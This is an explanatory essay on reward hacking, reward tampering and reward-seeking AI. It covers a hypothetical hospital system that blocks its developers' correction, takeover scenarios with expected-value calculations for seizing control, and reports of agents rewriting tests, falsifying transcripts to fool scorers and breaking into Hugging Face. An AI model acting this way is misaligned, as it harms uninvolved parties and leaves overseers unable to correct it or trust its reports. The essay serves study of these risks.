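Suppose a hospital uses a planning system to run its appointments, and a reward model scores the results each month. In the reward model's data, the waiting list ranged from 3,000 to 5,000 patients, and raters gave about one point more for every 100 fewer people waiting. The list now stands at 4,000. By opening evening clinics, the system could cut it to 3,500 and gain 5 points. The system also has a model of how the referral software works, and it predicts that rejecting every referral on file would empty the list. No rater has judged an empty list, so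 the reward model extends the pattern it has learned and gives this plan a gain of 40 points.

Any rater would be appalled by the result, so this is not rater deception. A policy that learned by trial and error would probably have rejected a few referrals first, and the correction loop would have caught the problem. The planning system skips that stage, so people can correct the reward model only after they see the empty list. By then, 4,000 patients have lost their places, and some needed urgent treatment.

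In Jenner's own, more technical example, the system gets access to the reward model's parameters, calculates which outcomes would score highest, and looks for actions that would bring them about. He thinks this exact plan is unlikely, and uses it to show how hard a capable system could optimize for reward. When researchers search for the image that a classifier rates as most like a dog, the result is not a picture of a dog. Jenner expects most outcomes this strange to be bad for people.

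### A reason to block the correction

The developers will want to restore the referrals, which would bring the waiting list back to 4,000. The current reward model scores that outcome lower than an empty list. Suppose an empty list earns 40 points each month. If the developers restore the referrals after one month, the plan earns 40 points. If the system first changes the passwords, so that restoring them takes a year, the plan earns 480. A system that compares the two plans by their scores under the current reward model will change the passwords, even if it places no value on its own survival or on keeping its goals.

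Jenner himself raises the possibility that the system may predict that developers will update the reward model unless it stops them, and that the update may score badly under the current model. This matters only if the system counts the points it would earn in later months. A system that counted only the points from this month's list might still reject the referrals, but it would leave the passwords alone.

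The sceptic in the 2023 exchange could accept all of this, because they assumed that no single output could do great harm. Jenner's argument applies when that assumption is false.

### Whether the reward model could withstand a planner

Jenner's best guess is that developers will need a deliberate solution, but he would not be shocked if the problem never appeared in practice, for instance because reward models became more reliable as they grew more capable. But they would have to be right about every outcome a planner could reach, which is much harder than resisting small changes to familiar inputs. Jenner also worries that a reward model able to judge every strange outcome might need goals and plans of its own, which could make it dangerous too.

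A less demanding possibility is that the highest-scoring outcomes are good, though not ideal. An empty waiting list is a disaster because the reward model did not account for how the list was emptied. If it had also rewarded completed appointments, the highest-scoring outcome might have been a hospital that treated too many people for trivial complaints. Developers could also score the actions themselves and penalise any search for ways to exploit the reward model, but that search is difficult to distinguish from ordinary planning, which is also a search for high reward.

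Detecting unfamiliar outcomes should be easier than scoring them, because a detector only has to flag what is new. An empty waiting list would probably set it off. Jenner thinks this could work reliably, but he sees two problems. A policy that pursues the score would also have an incentive to find outcomes that fool the detector. A penalty on novelty also changes what the policy pursues. A new drug that cured half the patients on the list would be unfamiliar too, and a capable system might try to prevent such changes.

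Developers could instead train many reward models and use the lowest score any of them gives. This helps when the models make different errors. But if they were all trained on lists of 3,000 to 5,000 patients, they may all overrate an empty list.

A KL penalty is effective against some plans but does little to prevent others. The plan to reject every referral scores 35 points more than the evening clinics. With $\beta$ at 0.5, ideal training multiplies the odds of choosing this plan over the clinics by $e^{35/0.5} = e^{70}$, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$. Even if the starting model chose it over the clinics only once in a billion times, the trained policy would choose it almost every time.

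Raising $\beta$ to 5 reduces the multiplier to $e^7$, about 1,100, and the plan stays very rare. But it also reduces the multiplier for the honest improvement. Evening clinics score 5 points more than doing nothing, so ideal training multiplies their odds against doing nothing by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.5 but by only 2.7 when $\beta$ is 5. Jenner makes the general point that strict enough limits on a system's plans can make it safe but useless. The calculation also assumes that training covers the situation in which the plan becomes possible. If a system first gets access to the referral software after training, it has not been penalized for misusing it.

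### Exploiting a reward model and tampering with it

Rejecting the referrals doesn't change the reward model, but locking out the developers interferes with how they correct it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *reward tampering* only for the second kind of behavior, and excludes cases where an agent games a reward function without interfering with it. An agent can tamper with the reward function by changing the program that computes the reward, changing the feedback used to train the function, or preventing an update to it. It can also tamper with the function's inputs, for example by sending it a false waiting list.

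Many writers call tampering *wireheading*, a word that recalls experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre through an electrode. The rats pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes wireheading as a kind of reward hacking, but stresses that it needs different remedies. More comparisons can teach a reward model that an empty list is bad, but they do not help if the agent controls which comparisons reach the model.

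Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a small grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. Two settings, $\theta^{\text{diamond}}$ and $\theta^{\text{rock}}$, are each either +1 or −1, and they determine the agent's reward at time $t$:

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

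The settings start reversed, so rocks earn points and diamonds lose them. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip a setting by standing on it. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the reward is 1 under the initial settings, −1 under the correct ones, and 3 if the agent has made both positive.

What the agent does depends on how it evaluates its plans:

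- A standard agent, which maximises the reward it will actually receive, makes both settings positive and collects everything.
- An agent that judges the future by its current settings, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges the future by its current settings, but plans as if they would never change, neither avoids the user nor touches the settings. It ends up collecting diamonds.

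The agent that avoids the user and the hospital system that changes the passwords act for the same reason. Each is pursuing the outcomes that currently score well on its faulty measure, rather than a higher score for its own sake, and a correction would get in the way.

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent built to plan as if the settings would never change has no reason to influence its reward function, however capable it becomes. This holds if the function affects nothing else in the world and the reward depends only on the state of the world. Such an agent still exploits a faulty reward model until somebody corrects it, so this design would not have saved the 4,000 referrals. It also requires designers to choose how the agent plans, whereas in RLHF developers choose the reward, and training produces whatever way of planning happens to score well.

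### Protecting the source of reward

The standard agent in the grid changes the settings because it pursues reward itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent might come to do the same. Suppose the hospital system receives high reward whenever patients do well. It could conclude that its goal is either to provide good care or to receive the reward signal. As long as the signal is accurate, the system would expect the same rewards under either conclusion, so it cannot tell from ordinary experience which is right. Cohen and colleagues find that, for a formal, idealised agent, no observation can refute the second conclusion. An agent that accepts it has an incentive to take control of the signal.

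Taking control of the reward signal might do little harm by itself, but keeping control is dangerous because people would try to take it back. Extra computers, power supplies and defences could each make an interruption slightly less likely, so an agent that wanted to be as sure as possible of its reward might never have enough of them. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food. Cohen and colleagues also discuss ways to avoid this, such as making agents short-sighted, risk-averse or imitators of people, but have concerns about each.

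Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), describes how an agent might get from ordinary training to that point. In her scenario, a company called Magma uses human feedback to train a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex plans well and understands how its training works. In the laboratory, people control its rewards, and Alex scores best by mostly doing what they want but misleading them when that gets more reward. Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands of copies, which advance research so fast that people can no longer follow it and have to base rewards on crude signs such as whether profits are rising.

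Cotra argues that seizing control eventually becomes the best way to get reward, almost regardless of what "reward" means to Alex. If it means a number in a data centre, Alex could seize the data centre and edit the number. If it means ratings from particular people, Alex could coerce them. If it means people's belief that things are going well, Alex could control everything they see. She regards this as training that generalised successfully, because Alex is still doing what it learned to do in a setting where people have lost control.

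Cotra expects a takeover to be more likely than not if the company trains the most powerful model it can without stopping, human feedback is enough to make that model transformative, and the company takes only basic precautions. She adopts the first and last of these assumptions to show what happens without special effort, and does not predict that they will hold.

### When seizing control pays

Suppose honest work yields 10 units of reward, while seizing the scoring system yields 1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the chance of success is $p$, the expected reward from seizure is $1000p$, which exceeds 10 when $p$ is above 1%.

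A system that puts its chance of success at one in a million will work honestly and look trustworthy. When its abilities improve, or people give it more access, that chance may pass 1%. Its behaviour would then change completely even though its aim had not, so a long record of good conduct would be poor evidence of what it will do next.

But the 1% figure depends heavily on what the system counts. The table shows several variations of the example, assuming that a system in control of its scores can give itself at most 20 units per task.

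| What the system counts | Honest work | Successful seizure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment either way, as above | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The same, with a penalty of 500 for failing | 10 | 1,000 | 34% |
| Reward over 50 tasks | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| The current task only, if seizure is quick | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| The current task only, if seizure takes longer than the task | 10 | 0 | Seizure never pays |

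A system that looks ahead to all the reward it could seize should also count the reward it would earn by continuing to work honestly. If it counts 50 tasks of honest work, the chance of success it needs to justify trying to seize reward rises from 1% to 50%. A 1% chance would be enough only if seizure were worth vastly more than a lifetime of honest work, and a cap on reward could rule that out.

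The penalty makes attempts rarer, but it also makes the system wait until it is more likely to succeed. If Magma catches Alex in a failed attempt and punishes it, Cotra expects Alex to become more patient, which would leave researchers with fewer warnings.

A system that cares only about its current task has no use for control that arrives after the task is over. Many systems would fall somewhere in between and give later rewards less weight. Suppose each task counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is below 1. Honest work earns $h$ per task, and successful seizure earns $m$ per task after $T$ tasks with no reward. If a failed attempt ends all reward, seizure pays when

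$$p > \frac{h}{m}\,\gamma^{-T}$$

With $h = 10$, $m = 20$ and $T = 7$, a system with $\gamma = 0.99$ needs a 54% chance of success for trying to seize control to be worthwhile. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it would need a 105% chance, which is impossible. Moderate short-sightedness can therefore remove the incentive if seizing control is slow.

### Whether training produces systems that pursue reward

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what trained agents optimise. In algorithms such as PPO, reward is a number that the training program uses to strengthen the computations behind an action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting litter in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing, which mostly concerned litter and bins. The robot may later discover that it could press the button itself. But doing so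 would train it to press buttons instead of picking up litter, and a robot that aims for tidy rooms has no reason to do that.

Turner rejects the common objection that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that pursue it. He argues that evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people pursue many other things. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as litter ending up in bins.

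Turner had in mind algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The two views are partly compatible. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward has reward as its target by construction, and Turner agrees that the share of computing spent on such search probably matters.

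Turner had assumed that an agent would develop other aims before it learned what reward was, but he later conceded that this was a mistake for language models. They learn about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He cites a study by Denison and colleagues in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

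If Turner is right, Alex would have no motive to seize its rewards for their own sake. The hospital would still be at risk, because its system might have learned to pursue a short waiting list and would reject the referrals for that reason. It might also resist correction. Quintin Pope, whose ideas influenced Turner's essay, points out that an AI might take control of the reward button just to stop people from changing its values. Cotra likewise expects Alex to seek control even if it has other motives, since almost any motive is easier to pursue when nobody can retrain it. Both points apply only to a system with ambitious aims beyond its tasks, and Turner's account of training does not show that the system would have them.

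### Measuring reward-seeking

It is hard to judge from a real model's behaviour whether it pursues reward, because a model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is a high score will often write the same answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two goals by changing what models believed about their graders. OpenAI collaborated on the work with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

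They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward a compact style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership prefers a longer one. A second copy learned the reverse. They then asked both for code and calculated

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_{\text{grader prefers compact}} - \text{rate}_{\text{grader prefers long}}$$

where each rate is how often a copy used the compact style. If the first copy used it 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 points. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap. One that merely picked up a style because the documents mentioned it should have a gap near zero, because both sets of documents discuss both styles.

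Højmark and colleagues ran this test on several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap grew between the early and late stages, including in versions of the test where the grader's preference conflicted with the user's. Gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero, so the model was not just becoming more obedient to everyone.

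The late model's honesty also depended much more on what it thought graders rewarded. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the task without that tool. Whether it kept the promise depended on whether the documents had described graders as rewarding honesty or finishing the task. A model like this could do well on an honesty test because it guesses that someone is grading honesty.

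To validate the measure, the researchers applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit their rewards. On the coding-style test, the gap for GPT-OSS 120B was 86 points, up from 33 before this training. Kimi K2.5 changed much less. Yudelson and Ivanov had trained the same two starting models to cheat and found almost no wider misconduct. These results suggest that a model can become very responsive to its grader without becoming hostile, though the two teams may not have tested the same trained versions.

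The experiment comes closer to showing reward-seeking than earlier work on exploits, but it does not refute Turner. He would count a system as a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose reward over completing its task, and his prediction also requires the system to interfere with the reward signal. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for a random odd number, stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The model chose reward over the task, but this is a single example and the model did not interfere with the reward signal. Writing code to suit a grader's taste is even further from seizing a data centre.

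There are also theoretical reasons to expect more reward-seeking as training grows. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that pursuing reward is one simple goal that works on every task, so every task can reinforce it, whereas a desire for short waiting lists earns reward only in hospitals. A system with a hidden long-term aim could score equally well, but it would also have to reason that scoring well now will serve its aim later, and training might remove this extra step because it never affects the score. Redwood Research still thinks it far from certain that reward-seekers will arise. A mix of narrower motives could also score well, and methods such as inoculation prompting may allow a well-meaning model to do so too.

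### How far ahead a reward-seeker would look

In the worked example, a reward-seeker's time horizon matters as much as its aim. Redwood Research expects a typical reward-seeker to care about its current *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward with its current action. An episode can be shorter than a conversation, because developers may give separate rewards for doing a task and for checking the work afterwards. It can also be much longer if many pieces of work contribute to one result.

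A model that receives its reward after writing a single program is unlikely to seize power before then, but it has far more time if it treats its whole deployment as one episode. Cotra's scenario is closer to the second case, since people judge Alex by how well things seem to be going overall. Companies that want systems to manage year-long projects may therefore be unintentionally lengthening the period over which those systems plan for reward.

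Training could also produce a system that cares only about the reward credited to its next action. If developers give a single reward at the end of each task, such a system behaves the same as one that cares about the whole task, because every action earns that same reward. The short-sighted system should be safer, since a takeover in one action is close to impossible. Redwood Research suggests that developers could encourage this short-sightedness, but doesn't find this very reassuring, because short-sighted systems might still cooperate with one another.

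### Whether reward-seekers would be easier to manage

AI safety researchers call a system a *schemer* if it behaves well in training to gain power for a hidden aim later. A reward-seeker should be easier to catch than a schemer. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers sincerely offer an AI full control of its own training inside a sealed container. A reward-seeker should accept and set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows developers will then refuse to deploy it. A schemer should decline because it values being deployed more.

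This works only if the AI believes the offer. Developers who penalise a model for failing the test may just teach it not to believe the next offer. They may also end up with a system that will give up reward now to avoid being replaced, which is much harder to detect. Competition makes this more likely, since a company that keeps finding misaligned models has to deploy one anyway, train against the warning signs, or fall behind.

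Reward-seekers might also be useful as monitors. If one copy of a model receives reward for reporting another copy's misconduct, it has little reason to protect that copy, whereas a schemer might stay silent because both copies share an aim. But a reward-seeking monitor will report only what its developers can recognise as misconduct. When the misconduct becomes too subtle for them, reporting it may earn nothing, and the other copy might promise the monitor a reward.

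Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such a system to a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog obey as long as obeying is the best way to get food, but it becomes a problem when the trainer can't see the dog or someone has spilled food nearby. AI systems doing safety research that people can't follow would be like the dog out of sight, because they would gain more by making the work look good than by doing it well.

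Larger rewards for honest work would make seizure less attractive. In the 50-task example, if the reward rises from 10 units per task to 19, seizure needs a 95% chance of success to be worthwhile, up from 50%. But Cotra points out that developers cannot always give the maximum reward during training, because a model learns only if better work earns more. Generous rewards are therefore more practical once training has stopped.

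A system that needs little to satisfy it is also easy to bribe. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that people trying to take power, or other AI systems, could offer it more reward than its developers do. It also describes how a system's modest aim might grow into an ambitious one if the system finds that reward makes no sense in its deployment and begins to reflect on what else it wants. An ambitious goal might need to arise only once, because it could then spread to other copies through shared memory.

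It is not yet clear whether a reward-seeker would be harder to retrain than another model. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a list by researchers at Apollo Research, puts this question first. They think the strongest argument for expecting difficulty applies to models that please their overseers now in order to achieve something else later. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish those models from ones that aim only for a high score, so a growing grader gap does not show whether a model would stop at the end of its task or keep working towards a goal its developers have never seen.

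## Agents that cause damage while chasing a score

The imagined hospital system could do harm because it controlled the referral software. A chat model controls only its own text, so it can mislead a grader, but any harm depends on what a reader does next. An agent, a model that runs commands and uses software over many steps, can change the things its grade depends on. If a developer asks it to repair a program that fails its tests, it can rewrite the tests. If it finds a route to the internet, it can interfere with computers whose owners have nothing to do with the task.

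Such access weakens the sceptic's assumption that no single output could do great harm. By late 2026, there was evidence from real systems on how often agents cheat and what can result.

### Coded tests and hidden scorers

Developers often train agents without a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance by running tests or comparing an answer with the correct one. These checks cover only the result, so an agent can exploit them. For example, if a test uses five lists, code that stores their sorted versions gets the same score as code that can sort any list. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that people often assume such checks are hard to exploit because they don't depend on anyone's opinion.

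New comparisons can correct a faulty reward model if raters recognise the exploit, but someone has to find the loophole in a faulty test and rewrite the code. Exploits of a reward model also tend to grow gradually, as the excessive apologies did, whereas an agent that finds the stored answers can go from failing to full marks in one attempt.

Some scorers' checks are hidden from the agent. This makes the scorers harder to exploit, but it gives an agent determined to pass a reason to look for information about them, possibly on computers it has no permission to use.

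Cheating on coded or hidden scorers shows what agents do when they can get the score without doing the task. This is only indirect evidence about learned reward models, which fail in different ways and need different fixes.

### How often agents cheat

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the newest models were getting impossibly high scores on some of its programming and research tasks. METR had tried the tasks on people and earlier agents to make sure the instructions were clear and the scoring was hard to cheat. The models still changed the tests or the scoring code, or found the answer METR used to check their work. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them, so they had not simply misunderstood what users wanted.

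Two later benchmarks measure how often agents cheat. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, tracks how often they take shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying someone else's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports its October 2026 results. In December, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a part on reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that for this part, Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated every variant five times. The second column of figures comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

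| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | – |
| DeepSeek | 75% | – |
| Gemini (3.8 Flash in the Tracker) | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok (4.7 in the Tracker) | 78% | 50.9% |

Claude cheated far less often than Gemini and Grok on both benchmarks, but it cheated almost three times as often on one as on the other, so a cheating rate means little without a description of the tasks. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructing an agent to do its own work sometimes reduces cheating. The rates in everyday work are probably lower, because a test of cheating has to give agents a chance to cheat.

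These rates also don't measure how much damage each case does. Faisal describes one of Gray Swan's scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

The largest collection of reports of damage outside the laboratory is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, which covers 3,607 public complaints from users about agents. A language model rated 79% of them as harmless or as causing a loss that users could recover from, 17% as costly to fix, and 3.4% (121 reports) as irreversible or critical. Only 217 reports were labelled "reward hacking", while 622 involved destructive actions.

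Nobody has verified these reports, and people are more likely to complain about a lost database than about a clumsy edit. It is also unclear how common such incidents are, because nobody knows how often agents worked without trouble. Most of the reported failures were minor, as the sceptic would expect, but some were not, and the label "reward hacking" applies to only a small part of what went wrong.

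### A measurement that cheating spoiled

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates the horizon by giving a model more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

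The estimate depends on how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its horizon must be shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If METR discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly 16 hours.

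In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counted exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task forbade as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
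|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The usual rule is accurate if the model cheated only on tasks it could not do, but it underestimates the ability of a model that cheated on tasks it could have done honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can measure.

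In itself, this failure was merely costly, since METR lost a measurement and no one was harmed. But developers and governments use such measurements to decide which safeguards a model needs. METR had to rely instead on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the general trend in AI progress. From these it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement may well have been correct, but a model with a dangerous new ability could produce the same three figures.

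METR took some comfort from how openly the model cheated. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report the cheating, OpenAI would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

This reassurance was premature in one respect. On 26 June 2026, the day METR published its post, agents in an OpenAI evaluation gained administrator control over part of the company's internal software. OpenAI later explained that it had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work, not on research runs like this one. METR could therefore infer little about the rest of the company from good monitoring in one part of it.

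### The attack on Hugging Face

Two weeks later, agents in another run of the same evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August.

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

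Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness did not give access to the flag. The benchmark's creators did not intend this, but they estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, and some ran for days. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents, so a low rate of misconduct per agent did not keep the damage small.

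According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of servers. They also used the accounts of other outside parties and damaged OpenAI's own systems badly enough that the company had to rebuild some of them.

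Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, and then stopped the evaluation. People could still shut the agents down once they understood what was happening, so this was far from a permanent loss of control. But it was more than a costly failure, because the victim had no part in the test, the developer didn't notice for days, and replacing passwords does not undo the exposure of private data.

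In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. But in METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone.

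### What the agents were trying to find out

Early accounts described the attack as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report likewise describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

METR reports that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the intended weakness. Much of what they did next was aimed at fooling or getting around that scorer. They hoped Hugging Face would have records of other ExploitGym runs that revealed how the scoring worked.

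METR had AI systems label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The systems labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

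The agents were worried about a transcript check that OpenAI had never set up, so METR believes they could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated. If they had known this, they might have cheated quietly, leaving OpenAI with inflated scores but no break-in. A stricter grader, or one that agents believe is strict, may discourage most cheating but push the agents that still cheat into doing more damage.

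The same fear led agents to work on ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified commands, all of them small and obvious trials. The agents rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, and as far as METR could tell, they were trying to deceive a program.

The agents did not behave as if each cared only about its own score. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help others. This does not quite rule out reward as a motive, since one agent reasoned that its own chance of success was already close to zero, so it had little to lose. But many helped when they had nothing to gain, and wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective".

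METR's investigation had clear limits. Three people, including Ajeya Cotra, who had written the scenario about Alex and Magma, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not run the research model themselves. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that these copies misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR states that it disclosed every removal important to its conclusions.

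### Whether training taught the agents to cheat

The July incident happened during an evaluation, which measures a model without changing it, so no reward made the agents more likely to repeat what they did. The scorer was also a coded check, not a learned reward model. The incident therefore can't show by itself that reward hacking in training leads to break-ins. That would require evidence that the agents learned the habit in training.

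OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that cheating had increased during the runs that led to the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. In another, the agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but its tools had no way to set one. It took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time, and again received a reward.

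Agents also tried to probe and exploit their environment more often during at least one of these training runs. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common, but serious cases, such as sharing data the agents were meant to keep separate, rose sharply.

In the earliest incident in OpenAI's account, from May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from files on the internet, but it could not reach them. It tried to break through the restriction, even though the task had nothing to do with hacking. So the agents in July did not need a test about cyberattacks to give them the idea.

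This makes a link to training likely, but it is not an experiment. A behaviour can become more common during training because training rewards it, or because a more capable model succeeds at things it already tended to try. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train a second copy of the model with the loopholes closed and give it the same evaluation. METR's agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reported that in July, before its investigation began, METR had called for independent inquiries into such causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

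Even a proven link would apply to tasks with definite results, where the graders seem to have been mostly coded checks. It would support Gleave's general worry that rewarding a model for an exploit teaches it more than that exploit, but it would not show that a reward model that overrates long answers produces agents that break into other companies.

### Other explanations

Other causes may have mattered as much as trained habits, and each predicts something different.

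| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weak containment | Better-isolated agents make the same attempts but harm nobody outside | OpenAI had warnings in June and early July and let the tests continue |
| Persistence at impossible tasks | Misconduct concentrates in unsolvable tasks and grows with working time | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no model had solved |
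| Influence of other agents | Agents seldom attack alone but join once others have started | Over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined |
| Habits from training | Cheating rises during training and appears in unrelated tasks | OpenAI found such a rise in its own records |

Weak containment explains why the agents' attempts to get out succeeded, but not why they tried. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using an improvised message board, and decided to let the run continue. After a larger compromise shut down an internal service in early July, OpenAI repaired the weakness and resumed testing within days.

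Persistence better explains which agents took part in the board. The tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of those discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also took part more often. In a Planned Obsolescence post, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. A commenter on the post suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to finish its task, and that hiding information and influencing the grader were useful ways to do that. This is plausible, but it differs little from an explanation based on training, because developers reward persistence. An agent that gives up gets no reward, while one that keeps trying will sometimes find an illegitimate way to succeed.

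The influence of other agents seems important in explaining why agents worked for one another, which persistence also fails to explain. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In the first round, before agents had seen anyone else's work, 33% cheated to pass an automatic check. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, and 34% among those that saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

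The effect carried over to new problems. On a fresh task, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These experiments had control groups, which the July incident lacked, although cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a company. They also show that misconduct can spread between agents without any training, in which case rolling back or retraining a policy would not address the cause.

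OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could cut the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold. A strong hostile drive should not disappear so easily, so this result favours the view that the models had learned loose habits. The reduction is less reassuring, however, where one agent's discovery can lead hundreds of others to join in.

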